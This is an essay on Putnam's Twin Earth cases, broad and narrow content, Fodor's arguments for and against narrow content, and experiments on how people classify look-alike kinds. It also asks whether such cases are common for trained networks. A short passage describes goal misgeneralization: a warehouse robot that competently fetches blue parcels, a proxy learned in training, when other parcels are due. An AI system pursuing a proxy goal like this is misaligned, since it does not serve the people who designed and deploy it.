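# Are Twin-Earth Cases Rare for Minds but Common for Trained Networks?

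## Twin Earth and the two kinds of content

A twin-earth case is a pair of thinkers who are exactly alike on the inside but think about different things because their surroundings differ. The philosopher Hilary Putnam devised the first one in the 1970s as an argument about the meaning of words. Philosophers of mind soon used it to ask how psychologists should describe the beliefs and wants that explain what people do, whether by the things in the world that they concern or only by what goes on inside the person. The question has mostly stayed in thought experiments about people, but it comes up in ordinary engineering with artificial neural networks. A network can give every right answer in training while responding to the wrong feature of its examples, and someone then has to say what it has learned to recognise or pursue.

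### Oscar and his twin

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet that matches Earth in nearly every detail, down to people who speak English. But the liquid in their lakes and rain, which they call "water", is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water. Putnam set the case in 1750, before chemists on either planet could analyse the liquid. Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth, has a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same feelings and the same interior monologue. When Oscar says "water" he is talking about H2O, but when his twin says it he is talking about XYZ, which Oscar has never come across. Neither man could know this, and Putnam reckoned that their scientists would have needed about fifty years to find it out.

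Putnam used the story to challenge the traditional theory of meaning, which assumes that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to. If Oscar and his twin are in the same psychological state but their words apply to different liquids, these assumptions cannot both be true. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

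Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" picked out H2O even in 1750, when nobody had heard of H2O, because someone who teaches the word by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water" intends it to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Science has to discover what counts as the same liquid, however long that takes. An English speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, though nobody could yet have caught the mistake.

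The answer works only if the stuff in the glasses and lakes is all of one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes that if some of Earth's "water" had turned out to be H2O and some XYZ, the English word would have applied to both. So a twin-earth case needs two lookalikes, with each thinker encountering only one. In other cases, both lookalikes exist in one world and the same person can encounter either. Baker's *Content and Context* (1994) points out that the English word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look similar but differ in structure. For anyone who cannot tell them apart, these are indiscriminable kinds.

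The water example is flawed because the human body is mostly water, so a man on a planet without H2O cannot be Oscar's exact duplicate. This does not affect the argument, because Putnam gave other examples in his longer 1975 essay, *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He imagined aluminium and molybdenum swapped on Twin Earth, and he discussed elms and beeches, which he said he could not tell apart. His word "elm" still applied to elms because he relied on other English speakers who could recognise them. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

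Putnam wrote about words, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts how Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge then argued that the same holds for thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, but his twin has no beliefs about water. Burge added the case of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because doctors use the word only for a disease of the joints. If the same man, unchanged inside, lived among people who used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments in general, their usage would give him a different belief, which might well be true.

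Most philosophers accept some version of this. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates only slightly when she says in the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." Tim Crane, Gabriel Segal and a few others deny that the examples show that any content depends on surroundings, and experimental philosophers have found that people's intuitions about such stories differ. But the debate over narrow content has mostly been among people who accept Putnam's conclusion.

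### Broad and narrow content

The content of a belief is how the belief represents the world, and it determines what would make the belief true. The content of a desire determines what would satisfy it. Broad content, which some authors call "wide", is what a state is about when this depends partly on the surroundings or history of the one who has it. Narrow content is determined entirely by what is inside the system, so exact duplicates always share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a penny's shape, which any exact duplicate would have, with its being in someone's pocket, which a duplicate might not.

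When Oscar says "water is wet", the broad content of his belief is that H2O is wet, while the broad content of his twin's belief is that XYZ is wet. The narrow content is whatever content the two beliefs share. A first approximation is that the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here is wet, but words like "liquid" and "lake" may have broad contents of their own.

Suppose both men are thirsty and each says "I desire a glass of water". Egan (1991) discusses this pair of utterances in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*. Described broadly, Oscar wants H2O. If someone secretly gave him a glass of XYZ, he would drink it and feel satisfied, but he would not have got what he wanted. Described narrowly, both men want a glass of the clear stuff from around here, and both reach for the tap.

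The distinction applies to beliefs about people as well as chemicals. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) uses the example of his own belief that Eisenhower played golf. His duplicate on Twin Earth has a matching belief, but it is about a different statesman, whom Stich has never heard of.

### Fodor's argument of 1987

Jerry Fodor wanted to show that the everyday habit of explaining what people do by what they believe and want could become a respectable science. Twin Earth was an obstacle to this, and in *Psychosemantics* (1987) he argued that psychology needs narrow content.

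1. Mental states cause behaviour, and they do so by virtue of their content. Oscar goes to the tap because he wants water and believes that the tap will give him some.
2. A science that explains things by their causes sorts them by their causal powers. Two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in the same circumstances, for all circumstances that the laws of nature allow.
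3. Exact duplicates have the same causal powers, because a thing's causal powers depend on its inner structure.
4. Exact duplicates need not have the same broad content. Oscar and his twin do not.
5. So psychology should not sort mental states by broad content. If it is to explain behaviour by content at all, it needs a content that duplicates share, and that is narrow content.

Most of the dispute has been over step 3. Oscar's desire gets him H2O and his twin's gets him XYZ, which looks like a difference in what the two desires can do. According to Jones, Mulaire and Stich's *Staving Off Catastrophe* (1991), Fodor replied that one has to compare causal powers across contexts. If one man lifts a chair and another fails to lift a similar chair nailed to the floor, this doesn't show that one is stronger than the other. Likewise, if Oscar were on Twin Earth, his request would bring him XYZ too.

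Fodor also offered a parody in which every particle in the universe is an "H-particle" while one of his dimes is heads up and a "T-particle" while it is tails up. Turning the dime over changes every particle's type. No physicist would want this distinction, since it makes no difference to what any particle can do, and Fodor thought the distinction between the twins' thoughts was just as useless to psychology.

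A harder objection is that the twins do behave differently under ordinary descriptions of behaviour, since Oscar asks for water and his twin asks for something else. Fodor answered that by this reasoning their brain states would differ as well, which is absurd. Egan shows that this answer fails by imagining two physically identical answering machines that produce the same sounds. One, built for the singles market, greets callers with "I love you". The other belongs to a hotel, and its callers hear the name "Isle of View". It is not absurd that the messages differ even though the machines are identical. But her example also counts against the objection, since a difference in the twins' behaviour under ordinary descriptions does not prove a difference in the mental states behind it. Her own view was that psychology does not have to ignore the surroundings, though it probably will.

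According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge's main reply was that scientists usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. A heart and a similar organ whose function is to pump waste are therefore different kinds of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other.

In 1991 Fodor offered a more careful version of his argument. He accepted that some facts about a thing's surroundings affect its causal powers, such as those that make a body a planet, and he proposed a test meant to include these facts but exclude broad content. Roughly, a property fails the test if its link to the effect is purely conceptual, as the link between thinking about water and asking for water seems to be. Baker answered with a case in which two duplicates appear on different quiz shows. Each looks at a piece of nephrite and says "The stone is jade". One wins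 because her community uses the word for nephrite, and the other loses because hers does not. No conceptual truth connects a belief's content with winning a prize, so broad content passes the test. This is a fair objection to the test. Whether psychologists need to explain who wins a quiz is a separate question, and Baker replies that nobody can rule it out in advance.

### Narrow content as a mapping

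What exactly do Oscar and his twin share? Fodor's answer in 1987, close to one that Stephen White had given in 1982, was to define narrow content by the job it has to do. It is whatever yields a broad content once the surroundings are in place. On this mapping conception, narrow content is a function in the mathematical sense, with surroundings as its inputs and broad contents as its outputs. A function is just a set of pairs, so one can write the narrow content of "water" like this:

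{(Earth, H2O), (Twin Earth, XYZ), …}

The dots stand for all the other places where someone internally identical to Oscar might have learned the word. Both men have the whole set and differ only in which pair applies to them. The same method works for goals. The narrow content of Oscar's thirst is {(Earth, to drink H2O), (Twin Earth, to drink XYZ), …}.

"Surroundings" here has to include history. If a spaceship carried Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would wake up still thinking about H2O and would mistake the local liquid for it. What his thought is about depends on where he acquired it, at least until he has lived on Twin Earth for a good while.

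One problem with this definition is that a narrow content is neither true nor false on its own. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, the thought that the twins share when each says to himself "Lake Superior is full of water" would be false for Oscar and true for his twin. Narrow content is also hard to put into words, because any English sentence has its own broad content. Fodor dealt with this by mentioning the sentence without asserting it. Jones and colleagues improved on this with a bracket notation, in which everyone who believes that water is wet, and every duplicate of such a person, believes that [water is wet].

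### Frege cases

Twin-earth cases are easy to confuse with Frege cases, named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, in which someone thinks of one thing in two ways without knowing that it is one thing. Saul Kripke's example is Pierre, who grows up in France believing, in French, that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English by living there, and comes to believe that "London" is not pretty. He never realises that the two names refer to the same city. In terms of broad content, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, yet he has made no error of reasoning.

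Oscar and his twin share an inner state that goes with two different things outside them, whereas Pierre has two inner states about one city. Philosophers have used both stories to argue for narrow content, which could give the twins something in common and could also keep Pierre's two beliefs apart. But the stories are independent, so showing that twins almost never occur would not settle how many people are in Pierre's position.

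### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually until the program's outputs on a set of examples are close to the ones its designers want. Nobody writes the rule that the network ends up following, and it may differ from the one the designers intended.

Suppose engineers train a network to sort photographs of ripe and unripe mangoes, and the photographer happened to lay all the ripe ones on a red cloth. The link between red cloth and ripeness is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. If the network then answers "ripe" whenever a photograph shows red cloth, it has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations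 a system encounters in training and those it encounters later. A photograph of a ripe mango on a white plate would be enough to expose the shortcut.

Systems that act can learn the wrong goal in the same way. Suppose designers want a warehouse robot to fetch the parcels due for shipment, and in training all of those parcels are blue. Fetching blue parcels is a proxy goal, which differs from the intended goal but calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though the reward in training was correct.

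The robot's training would have gone the same way if its designers had wanted blue parcels all along. In this it seems a little like Oscar, whose life would have gone the same way if the lakes had contained XYZ. By 1994 Fodor had dropped narrow content from psychology because he thought real twins were too rare to matter. This leaves open whether anyone needs narrow content if twins are that rare, and whether they are rare for networks.

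## Fodor's 1994 argument that psychology can ignore twins

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor gave up narrow content, seven years after arguing that psychology could not do without it. In the second lecture, which contains the argument about twins, he said he would argue only that the objections to reading psychological laws broadly are unconvincing, not that the laws should be read that way. Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, quote his tentative conclusion: "So maybe narrow content is superfluous." He could reach it without proving that twins are impossible, as long as they gave psychologists no good reason to recognise a second kind of content.

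### How content and computation could come apart

By 1994 Fodor held three views that are hard to combine. He still thought that psychology explains behaviour by intentional laws, which are generalizations about what people do given what they believe and want, other things being equal, and that the brain carries out these laws by computation, transforming symbols according to their form without access to their meaning. But he now also held that content is nothing more than information. On this view, called informational semantics, a symbol means what it lawfully varies with. A person's inner symbol for water means water because water reliably triggers it.

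It is a psychological law, for example, that people who want water and believe that turning on the tap will get them some will turn it on unless something stops them. In Fodor's account, one string of symbols in the head serves as the desire and another as the belief. A process finds the same shapes in both strings and triggers the action. It would do the same if those shapes stood for petrol. The law is true of people only because, in their heads, symbols of that shape stand for water.

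Nothing about the shape makes this so. What a symbol varies with depends on the world outside, and Fodor remarked that getting from the one to the other is like expecting a person's ears to "guarantee that one has siblings". Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, quote the remark and reconstruct his way out. In outline it goes like this:

1. Psychological laws are intentional, and computation carries them out.
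2. Computation responds only to the form of symbols, which is inside the head. Broad content is a relation to things outside it. So no computational state can guarantee a content.
3. The laws do not need a guarantee. They hold only other things being equal, so it is enough if content and computational state go together reliably, in this world and in others with the same laws of nature.
4. The link is reliable if exceptions to it are infrequent and unsystematic.
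5. Twins would be exceptions, because they have one computational state and two contents. Frege cases would be exceptions too, because they involve one content and two computational states.
6. In the world as it is, such exceptions are infrequent and unsystematic.
7. So psychological laws may well be broad, and narrow content may be superfluous.

In step 3, Fodor rejected the demand for a computational condition that is sufficient for having a given content. The demand is natural, because if computation implements laws about content, one would expect there to be such a condition. Fodor answered that only basic physics has laws without exceptions, so a psychologist can accept a link between computation and content that sometimes fails.

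Fodor used money to explain the difference between a reliable link and a necessary one. A perfect forgery would match a genuine dollar bill fibre for fibre and still be worthless, because the wrong people printed it. Yet nearly everything that looks like a dollar bill is one, so shopkeepers can usually go by looks. Fodor attributed this to the police, who catch counterfeiters. The forgery differs from a genuine bill only in its history and surroundings, much as Oscar's twin differs from Oscar. Brook and Stainton note that, for Fodor, whatever ties content to computation has to be at work now, as the police are. A story about how evolution once matched people's symbols to their surroundings would not count.

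### Water and jade

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes Fodor as saying that, as far as anybody knows, chemistry allows nothing but water to be as much like water as XYZ is in Putnam's story. XYZ is therefore nomologically impossible, meaning that the laws of nature rule it out, and a scientific theory only has to hold in worlds that those laws allow. A theory of the tides, for example, is not faulty because it would fail if gravity pushed things apart. Fodor had already limited his comparison of causal powers to nomologically possible circumstances in 1987, and in 1994 he applied the same limit to the twins themselves.

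This answers the XYZ case but not Putnam's other examples, because aluminium and molybdenum both exist, and so do elms and beeches. Fodor had a separate answer for the trees, which the book's title alludes to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can ask an expert, and Fodor counted this reliance on experts among the mechanisms that connect the person's symbol for elms with elms. This answer fails when there are no experts to ask, as with water in 1750.

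Fodor saw that his treatment of XYZ was not enough. In a passage quoted in Aydede's *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy* (1997), he called it "brusque" and said it would be "foolhardy" to claim that twin cases as such are nomologically impossible. "I don't claim that they are impossible, or even that they don't happen," he wrote, and he gave jade as an example. He also admitted that a psychology of broad content would miss some generalizations that a narrow one could capture. But he claimed that psychologists can fairly treat twin cases as "accidents" and dismiss the missed generalizations as "spurious".

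Summaries of the argument tend to omit that the jade passage plainly allows some real twin cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the point about accidents only as what would follow if twin cases turned out to occur. Brook and Stainton cite a later page of the lecture for the claim that twin cases do not occur in this world or in any with similar laws. Chemistry alone could support a claim that twins are impossible, but Fodor's claim that real twins are accidents needs some reason to think that they are few and that nothing produces them regularly.

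An example shows the kind of generalization that Fodor was willing to miss. Suppose that carvers in one valley have only ever had jadeite, carvers in another have only ever had nephrite, and nobody in either valley could tell the two apart. (If both valleys had both minerals, this would be a case of indiscriminable kinds, not of twins.) In each valley, the carvers rub a stone with wet sand before they pay for it. A broad psychologist has to record separately that carvers who want jadeite do this and that carvers who want nephrite do. A narrow psychologist can say once that carvers who want [jade] do it, using Jones and colleagues' brackets for what the two groups share. Fodor called such a generalization spurious, meaning that it only looks like a law. This sense of the word is unrelated to spurious correlations in machine learning.

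The carvers' similar behavior may not be a coincidence, though. If a third lookalike mineral turned up in a third valley, carvers there would presumably rub it with wet sand too, and coincidences, unlike laws, do not usually extend to new cases. Fodor's best reply is that a psychologist who uses only broad content can also predict what happens in the third valley. All the carvers want a hard green stone that takes a polish. "Hard" and "green" have the same broad content in every valley, so a broad law about people who want hard green stones covers everyone. The reply seems right for jade. It works as long as twins who differ over one thing still share plenty of other broad contents that explain why they act alike.

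### Oedipus as an exception

Fodor had to fit Frege cases into the same scheme. Aydede and Robbins use Oedipus to test the law that, other things being equal, people try to bring about what they want if they believe they can. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it. His mother was Jocasta, so in terms of broad content he wanted not to marry Jocasta and believed he could avoid it, yet he tried to marry her and succeeded. The usual response is that the law has to take account of how people think of things, which brings in something finer than broad content.

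Fodor preferred to keep the law and treat Oedipus as an exception. People mostly get what they want when they act sensibly, which would be a miracle if they were often unaware that something they wanted was also something they dreaded. So every psychology, broad or narrow, has to assume that people generally know the identities that matter to what they do. When someone misses one, the explanation lies in the symbols. Oedipus had one symbol for Jocasta and another for his mother, and his brain handled them separately.

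Such ignorance is probably not so unusual. Segal (2009), in *Keep making sense*, defends a more traditional view, close to Frege's, on which content is finer than reference. He points out that people can be ignorant of identities that would have helped them, as well as of ones that ruin their plans. Suppose a gambler with £1,000 to stake at roulette wants to win £36,000 and believes that putting the money on the winning number will do it. The winning number is 2. If the belief's content is read broadly, the gambler also believes that putting the money on 2 will do it, and so ought to bet on 2. Hardly any gambler will, though none has made an error in reasoning. Fodor could reply that "the winning number" is a description whose parts have their own contents, so it need not have the same content as "2". Segal answers that the same problem arises with simple names such as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus",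 which both refer to Venus.

### The missing mechanism

Brook and Stainton complain that, after the comparison with the police, Fodor never says what does the policing in the mind. He promises a mechanism that keeps content and computation together, then explains why none is needed. There is nothing for a mechanism to prevent if twins do not occur, and no need to prevent Frege cases if they are harmless accidents. Brook and Stainton joke that nobody would explain the lack of elephants on Lake Ontario by citing a mechanism.

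Brook and Stainton consider a defence on Fodor's behalf, that the mechanism may serve to keep the exceptions unsystematic. Fodor did write that systems with beliefs and desires always have mechanisms for making sure that they generally know the facts on which their success depends. Brook and Stainton reply that no mechanism inside a person can do this alone, because it also depends on the person's circumstances. Oedipus went wrong because he lacked information, not because he was careless, and nothing Fodor says shows that other people avoid such mistakes by more than luck. The only other explanation Brook and Stainton can think of is natural selection, for which Fodor had little enthusiasm.

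They call this failing "fairly parochial", at least for twins and Frege cases, and do not claim that the argument collapses. Fodor's best reply is that he owed his readers a reason to expect reliability, which need not be a mechanism. He gave a very good one for water, because chemistry rules out XYZ entirely, whereas police forces miss some forgeries. The reply is much weaker for jade, because chemistry allows the lookalike and Fodor gives no other reason to expect such cases to be rare.

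The lack of a reason matters most when someone extends the conclusion to new circumstances. If police keep forgeries rare, a visitor to a town without police can expect more of them, but if forgeries just happen to be rare, the visitor can't tell how common they will be there. Similarly, someone who knows only that twins have been rare among people so far can't infer that they will be rare for creatures with other senses, or for people in a world with many more lookalike materials.

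### The price of an exception

The phrase "other things being equal" is useful to psychologists, but it can be used to explain away any counterexample. Aydede and Robbins draw on Fodor's own earlier warning that if exceptions are allowed too easily, the law that Fs cause Gs, other things being equal, amounts to the claim that Fs cause Gs unless they don't. They suggest allowing exceptions only for cases that are both fairly rare and in some way pathological. Oedipus's predicament may be rare, but there is nothing pathological about him, since audiences can follow his story because his mind works like theirs.

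Fodor had a principle that was meant to earn the exception. He held that agents normally act as they would if they had all the information that God has, and he derived this from three claims:

- Nobody can choose A over B without believing that they would prefer A if they knew all the facts.
- The success of an action is an accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
- No psychology of beliefs and desires can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.

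Aydede and Robbins argue that the principle does not follow and that the first claim is false. At most, the three claims show that rational actions tend to succeed, and so that cases like Oedipus's are uncommon, but the law would still apply to him. Their counterexample to the first claim is a shopper in a hurry who has a dangerous allergy to mint and is also watching their cholesterol. The orange sweets on the counter contain cholesterol but no mint. The green ones probably contain neither, but there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that they contain mint. Taking an orange sweet is sensible, even though the shopper thinks they would probably have taken a green one if they had known all the facts. Fodor replied in correspondence that psychology can idealise away from choices with such unequal stakes. Aydede and Robbins found this ad hoc, since the only reason to accept it seems to be a prior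 commitment to broad psychology.

Their target was Frege cases such as that of Oedipus, who appears to break a broad law, whereas the carvers in the twin case don't. A carver who wants jadeite and believes that the market has some goes to the market, and so does a carver who wants nephrite and believes that the market has some. The broad law about wanting and trying is true of both. At worst, the psychologist has to say twice what could have been said once. Fodor therefore has less to excuse in the case of twins, and the warning about excusing exceptions too easily has less force.

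The point about rarity does carry over to twins, and it counts against Fodor. He had an argument that Frege cases must be rare, because people who often made mistakes like marrying the person they most wanted to avoid marrying would not do well. That argument doesn't apply to twins. The nephrite carver's plans don't fail because jadeite exists in another valley, and he may never find out that it does. So the general success of human action, which was Fodor's main evidence about Frege cases, is not evidence that twins are rare. Twins also don't meet the requirement of pathology, since nothing in either carver has malfunctioned.

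Aydede and Robbins conclude that a narrow psychology would be better if anyone could supply a workable notion of narrow content, because it could explain Oedipus along with everyone else. They add that Fodor's mapping conception of narrow content could not do this for concepts expressed by proper names. Fodor had used that conception mainly for twins, which may be why he gave it up so easily once he decided that twins did not matter.

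### The twins that remain

Fodor admitted that some twins are real, so the problem arguably persists. Twins had raised two difficulties for his theory. He had to explain why people with different broad contents act alike, and he used narrow content to do so. He also had to say what makes a twin's symbol mean one lookalike and not the other, and he tried adding a condition about the symbol's actual history. By 1994 he had dropped both devices. The impossibility of XYZ would be a good reason to drop them if every twin case were like water, but it doesn't address real cases such as jade.

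Fodor's later books offer an answer to the difficulty about explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes much of his later work on concepts as a defence of the 1994 view, including *Concepts* (1998), *LOT 2* (2008) and *Minds without Meanings* (2014), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In the last of these, they wrote that "Thoughts and concepts are individuated by their extensions together with their vehicles." The extension of a concept is what it applies to, and its vehicle is the symbol in the head. The concepts of the morning star and the evening star have the same extension, the planet Venus, but different vehicles, because only the first has the concept of morning as a part. Oscar's concept and his twin's have the same vehicle but different extensions, and the shared vehicle explains why both reach for the tap. This account has no role for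 the mapping conception.

This is a good answer for exact duplicates, whose symbols must match. But real people are never exact duplicates, and Segal thinks it very unlikely that many people's symbols for the same thing share a syntactic type. If two carvers in different valleys have symbols of different types, the symbols can't be what they have in common, and Fodor would have to rely on the broad contents they share, such as wanting a hard green stone.

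The difficulty about meaning is harder to resolve. Nephrite would trigger the jadeite carver's symbol just as well as jadeite does, so a theory on which symbols mean what they lawfully vary with must somehow exclude nephrite. Aydede reports two attempts by Fodor, both from 1990. In a footnote, Fodor suggested that distance could settle it. A person's "water" doesn't cover XYZ if the nearest XYZ is too far away to reach in a lifetime, but does if XYZ is close by and the person has just never come across any. Aydede asks what to say about people who could cross a mountain pass but never do because of a taboo, or whose descendants will have the means to cross twenty generations later. Any line drawn through such cases looks arbitrary. In correspondence, Fodor said he meant to develop this answer with the idea that laws can be local, so that only some hypothetical situations bear on what a symbol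 means. He seemed to think he didn't have to give a criterion for which ones. His other attempt relied on people's policy of using "water" only for stuff of the same kind as water. If they could tell XYZ apart, they would stop calling it "water" but would go on using the word for H2O. So their use of the word for XYZ depends on their use of it for H2O, and not the other way round. Aydede objects that people who can tell the two liquids apart have learned some chemistry, which changes how they are disposed to use their symbols. What they would do is therefore no evidence about twins who would still apply the symbol to either liquid. Aydede concludes that Fodor's theory gives twins the same content after all.

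Fodor can accept some of this, because a psychologist could work with a few words whose content is unsettled, just as biologists work without a sharp boundary between species. But this holds only while such words are few, so his defence again depends on how common twins are.

### Two tests

Fodor's argument would apply to any system, brain or not, that has states with content, follows laws about that content, and runs on machinery that responds only to form. Whether broad content is enough to describe such a system depends on how often its content and its inner states vary independently, and on whether anything makes them do so regularly.

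Fodor's argument requires the exceptions to be infrequent, but whether they are depends on what one counts. Jadeite and nephrite are one pair among the thousands of kinds of thing that people have words for, and most people could go a year without thinking about either, though a jade dealer deals with them every working day. Since Fodor was defending the reliability of laws, it is natural to count the occasions on which someone would use a law to explain or predict what the system does. By that count, a single pair of lookalikes could matter a great deal if much of what the system does involves that pair.

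The exceptions also have to be unsystematic, and Brook and Stainton stress that this is the more important condition. Suppose one banknote in ten thousand is forged and the forgeries turn up anywhere. A shopkeeper can ignore them. Now suppose forgeries are just as rare nationally but all come out of one cash machine. The owner of the shop next door can't treat them as accidents, because anyone who knew about the machine could predict them. Exceptions are likewise systematic if something about a system, or about how it came to be as it is, keeps producing them.

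## How minds keep track of kinds, and how often they fail

Fodor based his claim that twins are accidents on a few examples, and nobody seems to have tried to count twin cases. It would be more useful to follow a single thinker who moves to a new place, or whose surroundings change, than to count pairs like Oscar and his twin. No two people are exact duplicates, so that count would always be zero.

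### What to count

A carver from the valley that has only jadeite has never handled any other hard green stone, so in her experience whatever looks like jadeite is jadeite. If she moves to the nephrite valley, the stones there will pass all her tests without being jadeite. She is then in the same position as Oscar after his spaceship trip to Twin Earth. Her mistake is more than an ordinary one, because if she had grown up in the nephrite valley, she would have learned the same tests in the same way and ended up with thoughts about nephrite.

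The relevant measure is therefore the share of a creature's concepts or goals for which the real object and a look-alike coincide where the creature acquired them but differ somewhere it will go. XYZ doesn't count, because nobody will go anywhere that has it. Nephrite counts for a carver who travels, or whose valley starts importing stone, but not for her neighbour who never sees any.

Twins are rare by definition in the environment where a creature learned a concept. If a look-alike had been common there, the creature would have learned from it too, and the concept would arguably cover both kinds, as "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite. The claim that twins are rare is therefore nearly trivial unless it also covers changed surroundings.

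A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the surroundings. Suppose a creature meets both real specimens of a kind and look-alikes, and that look-alikes make up a fraction p of the total. It accepts a real specimen with probability a and a look-alike with probability b. Then the share of look-alikes among the things it accepts is

pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

At home p is zero, so this share is also zero, however crude the creature's senses are. For a perfect look-alike, b equals a and the share is p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seabird swallows 90% of the edible things it meets and 30% of the bits of plastic. If 1% of the items it meets are plastic, plastic makes up about 0.3% of what it swallows. If half the items are plastic, plastic makes up 25%. The bird's internal workings are the same in both cases, so a good record at home is poor evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

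The count also has to leave out thoughts about particular things, because twins are common among those. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, describes two women who sit down in different but exactly similar burger bars and each think "This table is greasy". One table is greasy and the other is only wet, so one thought is true and the other false, though the tables look the same to both women. Something like this happens whenever two people think "I am cold". These cases are frequent but systematic, and a psychologist can easily handle them by noting that "this" and "I" refer to different things for different thinkers. The claim that twins are rare is plausible only for words like "water" and "jade", which have no such obvious sign that their reference can vary.

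### What protects a concept from look-alikes

People can do little about how many look-alikes the world contains, but they have several ways of not accepting them.

The simplest way to keep track of a kind is to use many cues at once. This works because members of a kind share many properties. *Is metaphor a natural kind?* contrasts samples of gold, which share many properties because they share a structure that causes them, with things that weigh more than 50 kg, which have little in common except being heavy. Water is like gold in this respect. As *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* explains, someone who finds that one clear, odourless, drinkable liquid dissolves sugar can expect the next one to do so, because the chemistry of H2O is responsible for all of these properties.

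A substance without that chemistry would have to match each cue separately. If it had one chance in ten of matching any given cue, and the cues were independent, it would have one chance in 100,000 of matching five. So a look-alike will usually differ in some noticeable way, such as being too heavy or smelling wrong. The real chance of a match is higher, though, because cues are seldom fully independent. Jadeite and nephrite, for example, are both tough, often green, and able to take a polish.

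People can also test a sample instead of just looking at it. Scratching a stone, heating it or dropping it in acid can distinguish two materials that have looked alike for centuries. Testing is most useful when two properties have always occurred together in everything the person has seen, since waiting for more examples may never show one without the other. But it helps only if somebody has a reason to run the test and can do so without serious harm, and someone who tests a wild mushroom by eating it may die.

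Instruments add cues that the senses lack. Zoologists long treated Britain's most common bat, the pipistrelle, as a single species. Bat detectors, which make ultrasonic calls audible, revealed that some pipistrelles call at around 45 kilohertz and others at around 55, and genetic work in the 1990s confirmed that they are two species. Putnam's argument required only that Oscar and his twin had not observed the differences between water and XYZ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the two liquids did not have to match in every observable respect. The number of look-alikes a person faces therefore depends on which tests are available, and it falls as instruments improve.

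Fodor relied on deference to experts for elms and beeches. A gardener who defers to experts can still mix up the two trees, but the deference makes the confusion count as a mistake and gives the gardener someone to ask for a correction.

But deference also produces twins, as it did for Burge's arthritis patient. "Robin" is the name of one garden bird in Britain and of another, a kind of thrush, in North America. A British child and a North American child who have never seen either bird, and who know only that a robin is a garden bird with a red breast, may have very similar things going on in their heads and still be thinking about different species. Deference ties a word more firmly to a kind in the world, but it also makes what the word refers to depend less on what is inside the speaker's head. Any two communities that settle on different uses of a word will produce such cases.

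Finally, people seem to assume that the members of a kind share a hidden nature, or essence, that explains how they look and behave. This assumption gives people a reason to keep testing a sample and to reclassify it if it fails a test, though it can't expose a look-alike by itself. It also makes twin-earth cases possible for ordinary words, since XYZ would be water if "water" just meant anything clear and drinkable that falls as rain.

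### Would people call it water?

Philosophers mostly assumed that ordinary speakers share Putnam's verdict on XYZ. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested this on 600 people recruited online. Each participant read one story about a Twin Earth liquid, metal or animal that lacked the inner structure of water, gold or tigers. In half the stories it looked and behaved just like the familiar kind, and in the other half it did not. Participants chose between three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that there was a sense in which it was but ultimately also a sense in which it was not truly water at all. The analysis covered the 391 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

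| The look-alike of | Is a member of the kind | Is not | Is in one sense, is not in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tigers | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |

So only a quarter of participants gave the philosophers' flat answer about water. When the liquid didn't look like water, only 15% chose the two-sense answer and 81% said it was not water, which suggests that people don't agree to just anything that begins "there's a sense in which". A follow-up with 182 people gives weaker support. Participants rated the two halves of the statement separately on a seven-point scale, and average agreement was only a little above the midpoint for both, at 4.73 that there is a sense in which the look-alike belongs to the kind and 4.39 that there is a sense in which it doesn't.

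Tobia and his co-authors also found that the setting matters. Among 456 participants, those who read about a town rule, such as one on unapproved pools of water, were more willing to count the look-alike as the real thing than those who read about supplies for a university science test. The setting also mattered in a more realistic example, genetically modified salmon that only a laboratory could tell from ordinary ones. Both 150 online participants and 193 graduate students at elite American universities were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. The researchers concluded that people use two separate standards to judge whether something belongs to a kind, one based on appearance and the other on deeper causes.

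Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) directly tested whether such words have two meanings. Another 600 online participants read about newly discovered samples that looked exactly like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure. The researchers asked about these samples using three different sets of questions. The answers were consistent with hidden essence being the only standard, and they didn't fit the two-meaning view. Jylkkä and Haukioja had earlier concluded from two experiments, in *Psychological essentialism and semantic externalism*, that lay speakers believe in an external essence that determines what their words refer to.

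Because the results depend so much on the questions, it may be better to study how people use the words. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) criticises the reliance on intuitions for this reason. It tested usage instead and found that both descriptions and causal history help determine what the words refer to.

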